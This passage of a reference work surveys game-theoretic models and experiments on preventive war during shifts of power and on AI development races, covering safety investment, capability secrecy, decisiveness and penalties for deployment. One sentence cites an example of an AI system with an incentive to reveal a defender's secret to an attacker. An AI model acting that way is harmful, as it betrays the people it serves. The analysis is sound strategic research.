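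An early war was therefore worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens to the declining player, while a late one was worth only 1. A declining player who had already accepted at least 1 token would gain nothing by fighting later, so the rising player could keep the whole second prize. Peace was then worth at most 10 tokens to the declining player, so theory predicts an early war every time. The other versions each changed one feature of this baseline.

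| Version | Average payoff from an early war | Theory predicts | Declining players who fought early |
|---|---|---|---|
| War costs 1 | 15 | War | 71.8% |
| Baseline | 11 | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (70% to 30%) | 9 | Peace | 41.0% |
| War costs 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% |
| Rising player's later offer is binding | 11 | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can chat first | 11 | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner in all 20 rounds | 11 | War | 37.4% |

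In theory, players should switch from always fighting to never fighting once an early war is worth less than 10 tokens. In the first four rows, the rate of fighting instead falls gradually as war becomes less profitable. Quantal response equilibrium would produce this gradual decline. Caution probably also contributed, since a player offered 10 tokens in the baseline was choosing between a near-certain 10 and a gamble that paid either 15 or −5. Even so, 46.8% of the baseline players who received that offer chose to fight.

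Binding offers helped less than theory predicts, partly because rising players often promised too little. The declining player needed at least 11 tokens over the two stages to match the value of an early war, but the rising player promised less in 42.2% of cases. Declining players fought 59.8% of the time after those offers and 31.8% of the time after offers of 11 or more.

Two minutes of free conversation reduced fighting more than binding offers did, though nothing the players said was enforceable. Conversation may have worked by helping players agree on what was fair. Many settled on an equal split of the total, either 5 tokens in each stage or all 10 at the start. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 about 31% of the time after a chat, compared with 66% in the baseline. Trust in specific promises doesn't seem to explain the effect of conversation, because the rising player's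 announced plan for the second stage had no detectable effect.

Jiang and colleagues studied whether the outlook for the economy changes how people handle a shift in power. Two players shared a sum of money in each of 21 periods, and either could challenge the equal split. A challenge destroyed part of the money and divided the rest according to strength. One player's strength rose steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 while the other's fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The sum grew in one group, shrank in another and stayed constant in the third, but the total over the game was the same in all three. In theory, the groups should have made the same challenges, but conflict was most common when the sum was shrinking and least common when it was growing.

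However, a challenge in this game affected only the current period, so it could not stop the rival's rise. The experiment therefore shows that good prospects can make people less combative during a shift in power, but it doesn't test the motive for preventive war.

### Attacking on an estimate

In all of these games the players know when power will shift, but a government watching a secret weapons programme has to guess. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a programme with two stages. In each period of investment, a programme in the first stage moves to the second with probability ε, and a programme in the second stage produces a working weapon with probability λ. The watching state sometimes receives a report that reveals the current stage. Otherwise it can tell only whether the weapon is finished, which everyone would notice.

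When the two sides can't make a deal, the rival keeps investing and the watching state waits. In the case Bas and Coe concentrate on, it attacks as soon as a report shows that the programme has reached the second stage. But silence also makes it more suspicious. If it last knew for certain that the programme was in the first stage, then after *i* periods without a report its estimate that the programme is in the second is

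*Pᵢ* = *Sᵢ* / ((1 − ε)*ⁱ* + *Sᵢ*)

Here (1 − ε)*ⁱ* is the chance that the programme never left the first stage, and *Sᵢ* is the chance that it reached the second but did not finish. *S*₀ is 0, and for each later period *Sᵢ* = (1 − ε)*Sᵢ*₋₁ + ε(1 − λ)*ⁱ*.

Suppose ε is 0.2 and λ is 0.1. The estimated probability that the programme has passed its first stage is 18% after one silent period, 43% after three and 59% after five. A state that attacks once this estimate passes 55% will do so after the fifth period, despite a 41% chance that the programme is still in its first stage. The model can therefore produce wars over programmes that were far from success.

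If the second stage is faster, with λ at 0.4, the estimated probability that the rival has reached it never rises above 37.5%, however long the silence lasts. A programme that reaches the second stage usually finishes soon afterwards, so one that hasn't finished is probably still in the first. A state with a 55% threshold would never attack on silence alone, and might not learn of the rival's progress until the weapon was ready.

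Bas and Coe report that the progress of nuclear programmes, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain most dealings between a state seeking the bomb and a potential attacker. They also warn that attempts to delay a programme or monitor it more closely can encourage a state to seek the bomb.

### Would superintelligence shift power enough?

The argument for expecting a preventive war over superintelligence follows the two-period example closely. The first state to build it might outgrow every other economy, invent decisive new weapons, or find a way to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces. After that, nobody could punish it for breaking a treaty. Its rivals would depend on its goodwill, so they might prefer to fight while they still had a chance. If they could count on a share of the resulting wealth, they would probably accept superintelligence rather than risk a nuclear war.

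The argument for attacking early relies on the future being worth far more than the present. Suppose two states are evenly matched now, but one is certain to win any war in the second period. If each period is worth 1, an early attack is worth 1 − *c* to the other state, where *c* is its loss from fighting, while peace can give it the whole first-period prize. It has no reason to attack, even though it will end up with nothing later. But if the second period is worth 10, an early attack is worth 5.5 − *c* and peace is still worth at most 1, so attacking is better unless *c* exceeds 4.5. Superintelligence might well raise the stakes this much, but the losses from a nuclear war could easily exceed 4.5.

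The limit on what a declining state can lose matters only if nuclear deterrence survives. Fearon expects it to. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable. The attacker could never test such a complex operation under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads. On this view, even a state with an enormous economic lead couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The declining state could still protect what it values most, so it would have much less reason to gamble on an early war.

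Leaders may not believe this, though. In the same collection, Mueller argues that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike is technically impossible. Fearon's argument is more convincing about what AI could do than about how frightened governments would act.

No state has superintelligence yet. Bas and Coe (2011), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, find that when neither side has a new technology, war is more likely if one side has a better chance of getting it, or if both expect a war once either succeeds. By this reasoning, each government would have less reason to attack if the two projects were level than if one were clearly ahead.

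### Would anyone notice in time?

In the two-period example, the declining state attacks only if it thinks the chance of a shift is above 60%. A government may never be that confident about a rival's AI project. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If both points hold, an attack would be hard to time and unlikely to stop the rival's project, which also weakens proposals to deter such projects by threatening sabotage.

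Bas and Coe's model suggests that rapid progress could make an attack less likely. If AI systems took over most AI research, the last stage before superintelligence might be very short, as it is in the version of the model where λ is 0.4, so a state watching the project would have little time to catch it at its most dangerous stage.

But a government that understood this might attack on weaker evidence. The 60% threshold assumes that the two periods are equally valuable. In the evenly matched example with a future worth 10 and a war that destroys 1, an early attack is worth 4.5. Waiting is worth up to 1 if power shifts and up to 5 if it doesn't, so attacking is better whenever the chance of a shift is above 12.5%. Poor intelligence therefore does little to prevent an early attack when the stakes are high enough.

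### Could the leader share the gains?

A leading state could remove the motive for attack by guaranteeing its rivals a share of what superintelligence produces. A promise alone wouldn't be enough, since the leader could break it as easily as the players in Quek's experiment broke theirs. AI might supply better guarantees if reliable lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty, or if a superintelligent system would refuse to help its own government dominate other countries. Rivals would need to be able to verify either guarantee, and lie detection would reveal only what leaders intend now, not what they or their successors will want later.

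Growth might make sharing easier. Jiang and colleagues found less conflict when the sum being shared was growing, but their players couldn't gain control of later growth by fighting. If an early war decides who controls superintelligence, a larger future prize also makes attacking more attractive. Dong and Huang (2026), in *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War*, have registered an experiment on a related problem, where economic integration makes both sides richer but speeds up the shift in power. They predict that medium integration will lead to war and that high integration will keep the peace, because high integration lets the declining side threaten severe sanctions. That threat works only if the rising side still needs its partner, and a state with superintelligence might not.

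Rivals could also agree to stop or limit a project before power shifts. In separate work on nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe conclude that such deals are most likely early, while a programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. Only sanctions enforce an early deal, while the threat of immediate conflict enforces a late one. The late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early offer and keep building. If governments treat superintelligence the same way, the leading project would have a reason to continue until its rivals were almost ready to attack.

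## Does knowing a rival's capabilities make an AI race safer?

Knowing a rival's capabilities can make an AI race safer or more dangerous, depending largely on how close the rivals are. A developer that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut safety work to stay ahead, while one that discovers it has a large lead can be careful without falling behind. Formal models differ on which effect is larger overall, and a published result in favour of openness relies on a formula that fails a simple check.

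The danger in these models is an accident rather than an attack. Each side decides how much to invest in safety, and the winner may release a system that causes a disaster for everyone. The models assume that investing in safety slows a developer down. Rendall and colleagues also argue that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for its safety. They expect racing to encourage secrecy, which would reduce how much rivals know about each other.

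### When the strongest team always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score always wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

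A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when enmity is 0, and a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster when it is 1. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Skipping all precautions adds only 1 to a team's score, so when μ is large, a weak team usually can't catch up with a strong one by doing this.

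With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ = 2, the risk of disaster is zero when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% when each team knows only its own capability, and 42% when every team knows all capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, because the teams would be better off not knowing.

When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams need to take risks. The stronger team always wins, so a disaster is likely only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, strong teams take risks too if their rival is close. At an enmity of 1, a losing team would drop every precaution if that were enough to win. A leader that is 0.3 ahead must therefore lower its safety level to 0.3 to keep its lead, which means a 70% chance of disaster even if both teams are highly capable.

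The hazard weakens when teams are less hostile. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 1, the model's formulas give a 56% risk when capabilities are private and 42% when they are public. Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, except when capabilities are private and μ is large. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

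Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI teams were close to being ignorant of their own capabilities, since researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. That ignorance is difficult to preserve. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system learns a fact about a defender and can reveal it to an attacker. The defender would be better off if the system had committed in advance to say nothing, but once the system knows the fact, it has an incentive to disclose it.

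### Adding luck to the race

In reality the strongest team might lose because a rival has a better idea. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalised the model to allow for this. Two states have capabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂, again random numbers between 0 and μ, and choose safety levels *s*₁ and *s*₂ between 0 and 1. Each state's performance *k* is *x* − *s*. State 1 wins with probability

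*P*₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

This is a logistic contest function, in which a bigger lead in performance raises the chance of winning but never guarantees it. The parameter *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a small lead matters. If state 1 leads by 0.2 in performance, it wins about 60% of the time when *m* is 2 and about 83% of the time when *m* is 8. As *m* grows without limit, the stronger performer becomes certain to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

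Writing enmity as η, state 1 can expect a payoff of

*s*₁*P*₁ + (1 − η)*s*₂*P*₂

The first term is state 1's chance of winning safely. The second is its rival's chance of winning safely, multiplied by how much state 1 values that outcome. A disaster is worth zero to both states.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers must search a wide range of ideas, and high when a technology refines an existing one. Enmity can be high because two states are old rivals, or because the technology would give the winner a large advantage. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. Even bitter rivals are unlikely to take large risks to build a slightly better tank.

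The analysis compares three information conditions: capabilities are unknown to everyone, known only to the state that has them, or public. In all three, states know the decisiveness of the race and the level of enmity.

### Two rivals who can see each other

The payoff function shows why discovering a close rival is dangerous. The figures in this example are this reference's own calculations, and they assume an enmity of 1 and public capabilities.

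With enmity at 1, a state's payoff is just its safety multiplied by its chance of winning. A little more safety makes a win worth more but also makes it less likely. The two effects balance when

safety = 1 / (*m* × the rival's chance of winning)

with a maximum of 1. Suppose *m* is 8 and the states are equally capable. Each wins half the time, so each chooses a safety level of 1 / (8 × 0.5) = 0.25, and the race ends in disaster 75% of the time.

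Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to win with probability 0.8, leaving its rival with probability 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 1 / (8 × 0.2) = 0.625, and the rival chooses 1 / (8 × 0.8), or about 0.16. The winner's expected safety is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 0.53, so the chance of disaster falls to about 47%.

The leader in this example needs a capability advantage of about 0.64, and it gives up nearly three-quarters of that to be safer. The laggard cuts its safety from 0.25 to 0.16. The race is safer overall only because the leader is more careful and usually wins.

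Lower decisiveness makes equal rivals more careful, because cutting corners does less to improve their chances. They choose a safety level of 2 / (*m*η), where *m* is decisiveness and η is enmity. With enmity at 1, safety rises from 0.25 when *m* is 8 to 0.5 when *m* is 4, and reaches 1 when *m* is 2. Less enmity has a similar effect. When *m* is 8, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 raises safety from 0.25 to 0.5.

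### Is it safer to keep capabilities private?

When capabilities are public, some states learn that they have a clear lead and others learn that their rival is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that public information makes the race safer overall, except when the race is highly decisive. With μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, they find that public information becomes the more dangerous condition once *m* rises above about 6.

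The proposed explanation is that the effect of luck depends on whether capabilities are public. When they are public, most of the danger comes from close rivals, who quickly become more careful as the race becomes less decisive. When capabilities are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that don't know how strong their rival is. In the model's solution, these states keep taking risks as decisiveness falls.

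However, the published formula for private information seems to be wrong when luck matters. Suppose the two states always have equal capabilities, and both know this. They should then choose the same safety level whether capabilities are private or public. At an enmity of 1, the payoff function gives a safety level of 2/*m*, but the private-information formula gives about 1.39/*m*. In this case, the formula makes secrecy look more dangerous than it is.

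Secrecy also appears safer in a second calculation made for this reference, which solves the payoff function directly for a simple case. Each state is equally likely to be weak or strong, the two levels are 0.64 apart, and enmity is 1. The table shows the chance of disaster.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Private capabilities | Public capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54% | 61% |
| 5 | 44% | 50% |
| 3 | 23% | 27% |

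Races are safer when capabilities are private at every level of decisiveness in the table, including levels well below 6. A strong state that doesn't know whether its rival is strong or weak chooses a safety level between the levels it would choose if it knew. When capabilities are public, it chooses a high level against a weak rival and a much lower one against a strong rival. Making capabilities public therefore loses more safety in close races than it gains in unequal ones.

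The calculation covers only two capability levels and the maximum enmity, so it doesn't show that secrecy is always safer. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas still favour openness in some races between less hostile teams. But the calculation does show that low decisiveness alone is a weak argument for revealing capabilities, and that the threshold of 6 is not a reliable guide to policy.

A race looks safer still when nobody knows even their own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this condition is always at least as safe as private information. Each state knows only that it has an even chance of being ahead, so it has less reason to take risks. At *m* = 8, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, their formula gives a 9% risk of disaster.

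### What else raises the risk?

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a more decisive race is more dangerous when capabilities are unknown or private, unless the risk is already zero. When capabilities are public, they prove only that an extremely decisive race is more dangerous than one decided almost entirely by luck. In their simulations with public capabilities, risk rises sharply with decisiveness, then declines slightly once decisiveness (*m*) exceeds 20. More enmity never makes a race safer, and it increases risk most when the race is also decisive. Risk is lower when states consider a disaster worse.

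The race is also more dangerous if the loser's system can cause harm. Each state then bears the whole loss of speed from its own safety work but receives only part of the benefit, so both do less of it. Suppose capabilities are unknown, μ is 1.44, enmity is 0.9 and the race is perfectly decisive. If only the winner's safety matters, each state chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk is 20%. If both states' safety matters equally, each chooses 0.44 and the risk is 56%. Frontier AI may resemble the more dangerous case, because a company that comes second can still release a harmful system.

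Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases that cover small and large capability gaps under secrecy and openness. In the late 1950s, the United States believed it was far behind in long-range missiles and rushed to build them, while Soviet leaders exaggerated their programme. The Soviet launch of Sputnik revealed a close race, and the United States sped up its satellite project in response. South Africa kept its nuclear programme hidden and did not provoke a race. Most states without nuclear weapons know how far behind they are and have not tried to catch up.

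These cases fit the model only loosely. The United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 of these missiles to the Soviet Union's four, but it still built more than 1,000 by 1965. A mistaken belief that it was behind can't explain that expansion.

The atomic bomb is their main example of rising decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a weapon, and it gave speed priority over safety. But the United States had also entered the war by then, so enmity had risen along with decisiveness. We can't tell from this case which of them made the United States more willing to take risks.

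### When a laggard gambles

In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states choose their safety levels once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rivals that learn over time and decide when to deploy a technology. Knowledge has three levels, and each side can see which level the other has reached. A side can deploy the most powerful version it can build, or wait until it knows more. At the second level it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level the technology is completely safe.

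In this model the winner receives 0, the loser receives minus the level of enmity, and both sides receive −1 if there is a disaster. Suppose the rival is certain to win unless the laggard acts now. Deploying gives the laggard a 9% chance of winning, an 11% chance of causing a disaster and an 80% chance of achieving nothing, in which case the rival wins. If enmity is 0.6, waiting is worth −0.6 and deploying is worth −0.11 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.59, so the laggard deploys even though it is more likely to cause a disaster than to win. If enmity is 0.5, waiting is worth −0.5 and deploying is worth −0.51, so it waits.

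A close race can be safer than an unequal one because a laggard that catches up can deploy an equally powerful version of the technology that it understands better. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues find that a tie is safer when enmity is high and even the laggard's less advanced technology has a reasonable chance of winning. They find the opposite when enmity is moderate or the laggard isn't very capable, because the laggard then takes no risks unless it catches up.

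This seems to contradict the earlier example, where a gap made the race safer even at maximum enmity, but the models differ in what the leader can do. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a leader can use its advantage to be more careful and still probably win. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a reckless laggard may win or cause a disaster before the leader has finished learning, which gives the leader a reason to hurry too.

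In the model, safer technology can also make a race more dangerous. In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3 and one side is ahead. If deploying the most powerful version carries a 21% risk of disaster, both sides wait, and if the side that is behind catches up, they deploy the weaker version. The overall risk works out to about 4%. If safety research cuts the risk of the most powerful version to 16%, both sides deploy it at once, and the overall risk rises to about 17%.

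A developer that shares a safety advance with its rivals may encourage them to deploy a system they would otherwise have held back. Stafford and colleagues note that this is less likely when the rivals are highly hostile, because they may already be using their most powerful technology. In that case, further safety improvements are straightforwardly beneficial.

In this model, openness may make the race safer if it lets a hostile laggard catch up, but it makes the race more dangerous if it lets a hopeless laggard become just strong enough to gamble. A side with a temporary lead may also take more risks if it expects its rival to copy its work soon.

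### Sharing knowledge to prevent a race

Information is more useful when rivals can make a deal and punish cheating. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a long race in which the leader gives the laggard some of its older technology, and the laggard stops its own research in return. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares a less advanced one, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both go back to racing.

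The leader benefits because it will reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research, and both sides suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. The laggard can still resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its promise.

When the stakes are high and ordinary AI advances are moderately valuable, the deal may work only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one example, it works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. With a lead of one, the laggard prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, while with a lead of three or more, the leader prefers to race because it doesn't fear the laggard enough to share.

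Higher stakes can make this deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager cut the penalty for losing in the example from 4 to 1 per period, the leader no longer shared, whatever the gap, because a race threatened it less. If ordinary advances are much less valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind may stop competing even without a deal.

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing technology would work. While the laggard is out, the leader keeps researching and pulls further ahead, so it eventually has no reason to keep paying. If the laggard can foresee this, it won't agree to stop. Sharing technology eases this commitment problem by keeping the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

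Stafford and Trager find that the deal can survive under some conditions when the laggard can research in secret, and also when the leader can hide its discoveries. In the first case, the laggard has less reason to cheat if transformative AI is probably far off, or if secret experiments might cause damaging accidents that would also reveal the cheating. In the second, the leader can share technology on a fixed schedule, although the deal may collapse if bad luck leaves the leader with nothing new to share.

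Stafford and Trager compare the deal to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and gained access to civilian nuclear technology. The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted a treaty that only banned the spread of weapons. They added provisions on sharing technology after other countries objected, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade.

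The treaty is encouraging but imperfect evidence. About 40 states could build nuclear weapons and only nine have them, but alliances and security guarantees also discouraged states from building them. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite find that states receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. Sharing AI could have the same problem, since a system that helps with ordinary programming may also speed up research on more powerful AI. A leader would need to find technology that is valuable enough to persuade the laggard to hold back but doesn't help it catch up.

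### Are frontier AI races decisive?

Decisiveness is separate from the size of the prize. Winning a lottery could make someone rich, but buying one more ticket barely improves their chance of winning. Similarly, superintelligence could give the winner enormous power even if luck largely determines who builds it first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a logistic contest with separate parameters for technological uncertainty, which works as the inverse of decisiveness, and the winner's advantage, which plays the same role as enmity. Evidence that AI will be powerful therefore supports high enmity, not high decisiveness.

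Other models assume that the race is decisive. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances 1 step by choosing safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development. The company that has advanced furthest when the race ends receives the whole final prize, or shares it if there is a tie. Researchers can use such a game to study how players behave in a decisive race, but not to find out whether real companies are in one.

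The most direct evidence would be how much a developer's chance of winning rises when it does slightly less safety work. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, if one of two equal rivals cuts its safety level by 0.1, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% when *m* is 2, and to 69% when *m* is 8. Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, but records of how companies work could help estimate them. If safety testing takes two weeks and the dates when companies reach major milestones often shift by several months for unrelated reasons, skipping the tests would rarely change the winner. If companies repeatedly reach the same milestones within days of each other, and those with more computing power reliably get there first, skipping the tests could greatly improve a company's chance of winning.

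Researchers could also test how well forecasters can predict which company will reach the next milestone first, using each company's computing power, staff and recent progress. The more often the forecasts are right, the more the race probably depends on measurable advantages rather than on luck or hidden differences. The milestone would have to be one where coming first brings a lasting advantage, because companies that take turns releasing the best model may all stay in business.

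Public releases are an unreliable record of who is ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the gap between what AI companies have released and what they have internally, where rivals see new capabilities only after a delay. If the company with the best public model keeps changing, the race may be unpredictable, or companies may be releasing their models at different times. Telling these apart would require dated records of each company's internal progress, which its rivals can't see.

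## Does fear of a shared catastrophe restrain a race?

Fear of a shared catastrophe restrains a developer only if holding back makes the catastrophe less likely. During the Cold War, a superpower that didn't attack could usually expect the peace to continue. An AI developer that holds back may let a rival deploy an equally dangerous system. If so, even the prospect of human extinction gives the developer no reason to wait. Formal models of AI races give opposite results mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how a rival would respond to restraint.

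### Why a worse catastrophe might not delay deployment

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who are each trying to deploy AGI first. The player who does so, the leader, spends *I*. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize worth *V*, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share *S*. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are

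leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A player is indifferent between leading and following when these are equal. Both contain the term −(1 − π)*D*, so it cancels, which leaves

(1 − *S*)π*V* − *I* = *S*π*V*

and therefore

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

Players deploy once the prize is worth more than a threshold that does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is safe with probability 0.8 and the follower gets nothing. The threshold is then 10 / 0.8 = 12.5, whether the harm from the catastrophe, *D*, is 100 or 1,000.

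If the prize is worth 30 and *D* is 100, leading is worth 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and following is worth −20. Each player would therefore rather lead than follow, although both would get zero if nobody deployed. The leader expects to gain only if the prize exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the "suicide region", because players deploy there even though they expect a net loss. If *D* rises to 1,000, the region extends from 12.5 to 262.5.

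The size of the catastrophe cancels out, but its probability still matters somewhat because a developer gets no prize for an unsafe system. If the chance of safety fell from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold would rise from 12.5 to 20. A serious but survivable accident might therefore delay deployment a little by making developers less confident that their systems are safe. Tan predicts that such warnings won't stop the race, since the winner would still take everything.

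### What is different about a nuclear standoff?

In Tan's version of a nuclear standoff, a state that doesn't attack keeps the status quo, which is worth zero. If π is now the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, the state attacks only when the prize exceeds

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

With the same numbers as before, this threshold is 37.5 when *D* is 100 and 262.5 when *D* is 1,000, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

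Deploying AGI also breaks even at these prizes. Attacking in the standoff has the same payoff as deploying in the AGI race, and only the value of waiting differs. Waiting avoids the catastrophe in the standoff but not in the AGI race, because Tan assumes that a waiting developer's rival will deploy a system that is just as likely to fail.

Both cases fit a more general formula. Let *q* be the chance of avoiding a catastrophe if one side holds back. If the follower gets no share of the prize, the threshold for going first is

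(*I* + (*q* − π)*D*) / π

The table keeps *I* at 10 and π at 0.8, and varies what happens when one side holds back.

| If one side holds back | *q* | Threshold when *D* = 100 | Threshold when *D* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival holds back too | 1 | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| The rival deploys a safer system | 0.9 | 25 | 137.5 |
| The rival deploys an equally safe system | 0.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| The rival deploys a less safe system | 0.75 | 6.25 | Deploys whatever the prize |

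Fear of catastrophe therefore cancels out completely only when holding back leaves the risk unchanged. If one developer holds back, its rival might no longer fear losing and so spend longer on safety, as leaders with a large advantage do in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Fear of catastrophe would then restrain the first developer even if its rival was certain to deploy eventually.

A nuclear state may fear a pre-emptive strike, but its ability to retaliate gives its enemy a reason not to launch one. A critic quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, argues that this kind of deterrence doesn't work for AGI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but if AGI is as dangerous as some people fear, building it is the same as using it. A developer that had stopped work couldn't retaliate by suddenly building its own.

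### Making the leader pay, or share

Tan compares the players' choices with what would be best for the pair. Together they lose 2*D* in a catastrophe, so deployment is worthwhile for the pair only if the prize exceeds (*I* + 2(1 − π)*D*) / π, which is 62.5 when *D* is 100.

A penalty that falls only on the leader doesn't cancel out. If the leader must pay *K* when its system fails, the threshold for deploying first becomes (*I* + (1 − π)*K*) / π. Setting *K* at 2*D*, or 200 in the example, raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. Tan acknowledges that nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, but a penalty of 50 would still double the threshold to 25.

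Nobody could collect a penalty after human extinction, so Tan wants developers to deposit the money before they deploy. They would lose it if they deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the system failed. This doesn't quite match the formula, in which the leader pays only if the system fails. If an uncertified developer is certain to lose the money, a deposit of 40 is enough to produce the threshold of 62.5. The scheme also needs an authority that can take the deposit, and while companies in one country have such an authority over them, rival governments don't.

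Sharing the prize works by making it less important to be first. When *D* is 100, giving the follower 40% of the prize raises the threshold to 62.5. When *D* is 1,000, players wait until deployment is worthwhile for the pair only if the follower gets at least about 49%. With an equal split, nobody gains by going first, however large the prize. But the commitment problem remains, because a much stronger winner could break its promise to share.

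### When a larger cost makes restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a model in which the prospect of a sufficiently bad catastrophe can restrain both sides. Two countries each choose a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

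Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25. The table shows one country's expected payoff for two values of *c*. The game is symmetric, so its rival faces the same payoffs.

| Own choice | Rival at baseline, *c* = 10 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 10 | Rival at baseline, *c* = 30 | Rival accelerates, *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Accelerated | 70 | 50 | 50 | 30 |

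When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever its rival does. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both stayed at the baseline. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does.

When *c* is 30, a country that expects its rival to stay at the baseline does better by staying there too, but it still accelerates if it expects its rival to accelerate. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, and both countries are better off in the one where neither accelerates. Staying at the baseline becomes the better response to a rival that stays there when *c* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the value of the improved chance of coming first, which is 20 here.

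Once restraint can be stable, it depends on how much each country trusts the other. With *c* at 30, the baseline is a country's better choice only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to choose it too. In general the required probability is 20/*c*, so a worse catastrophe makes restraint easier by reducing the trust it needs. When *c* is 200, the required probability is 10%.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, also see the race as a problem of trust. They argue that a superintelligence powerful enough to justify a race would also make racing extremely dangerous, because rivals might go to war over it or lose control of it.

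### Can rivals stop once the race is under way?

Tan's cancellation also occurs in the model that Abraham and colleagues use. If the rival accelerates, a country gains 20 by accelerating too, whether *c* is 10 or 30, because it incurs *c* either way. The models differ when the rival might hold back. Abraham and colleagues assume both countries can avoid the added risk if they both hold back, while Tan assumes one player's restraint can't stop the rival from deploying.

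Tan attributes the difference to timing. He thinks Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before the race begins, whereas his own players are already racing and assume their opponent will accelerate. But a race that has begun can still stop if each side can respond to the other before either deploys a dangerous system.

Abraham and colleagues also model a longer race, in which AGI may arrive in any round and countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. Each country stays at the baseline until the other accelerates, then accelerates permanently. Suppose *c* is 10, which would make a single-round race a prisoner's dilemma. In each round before AGI arrives, a country earns 6 if both stay at the baseline, 5 if both accelerate and 8 if it accelerates alone. The threat of permanent acceleration keeps both at the baseline if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each round. If the chance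 is 50%, they accelerate, because the race will probably end before punishment matters. So Tan is probably right that restraint becomes harder near the end, even if it was possible earlier.

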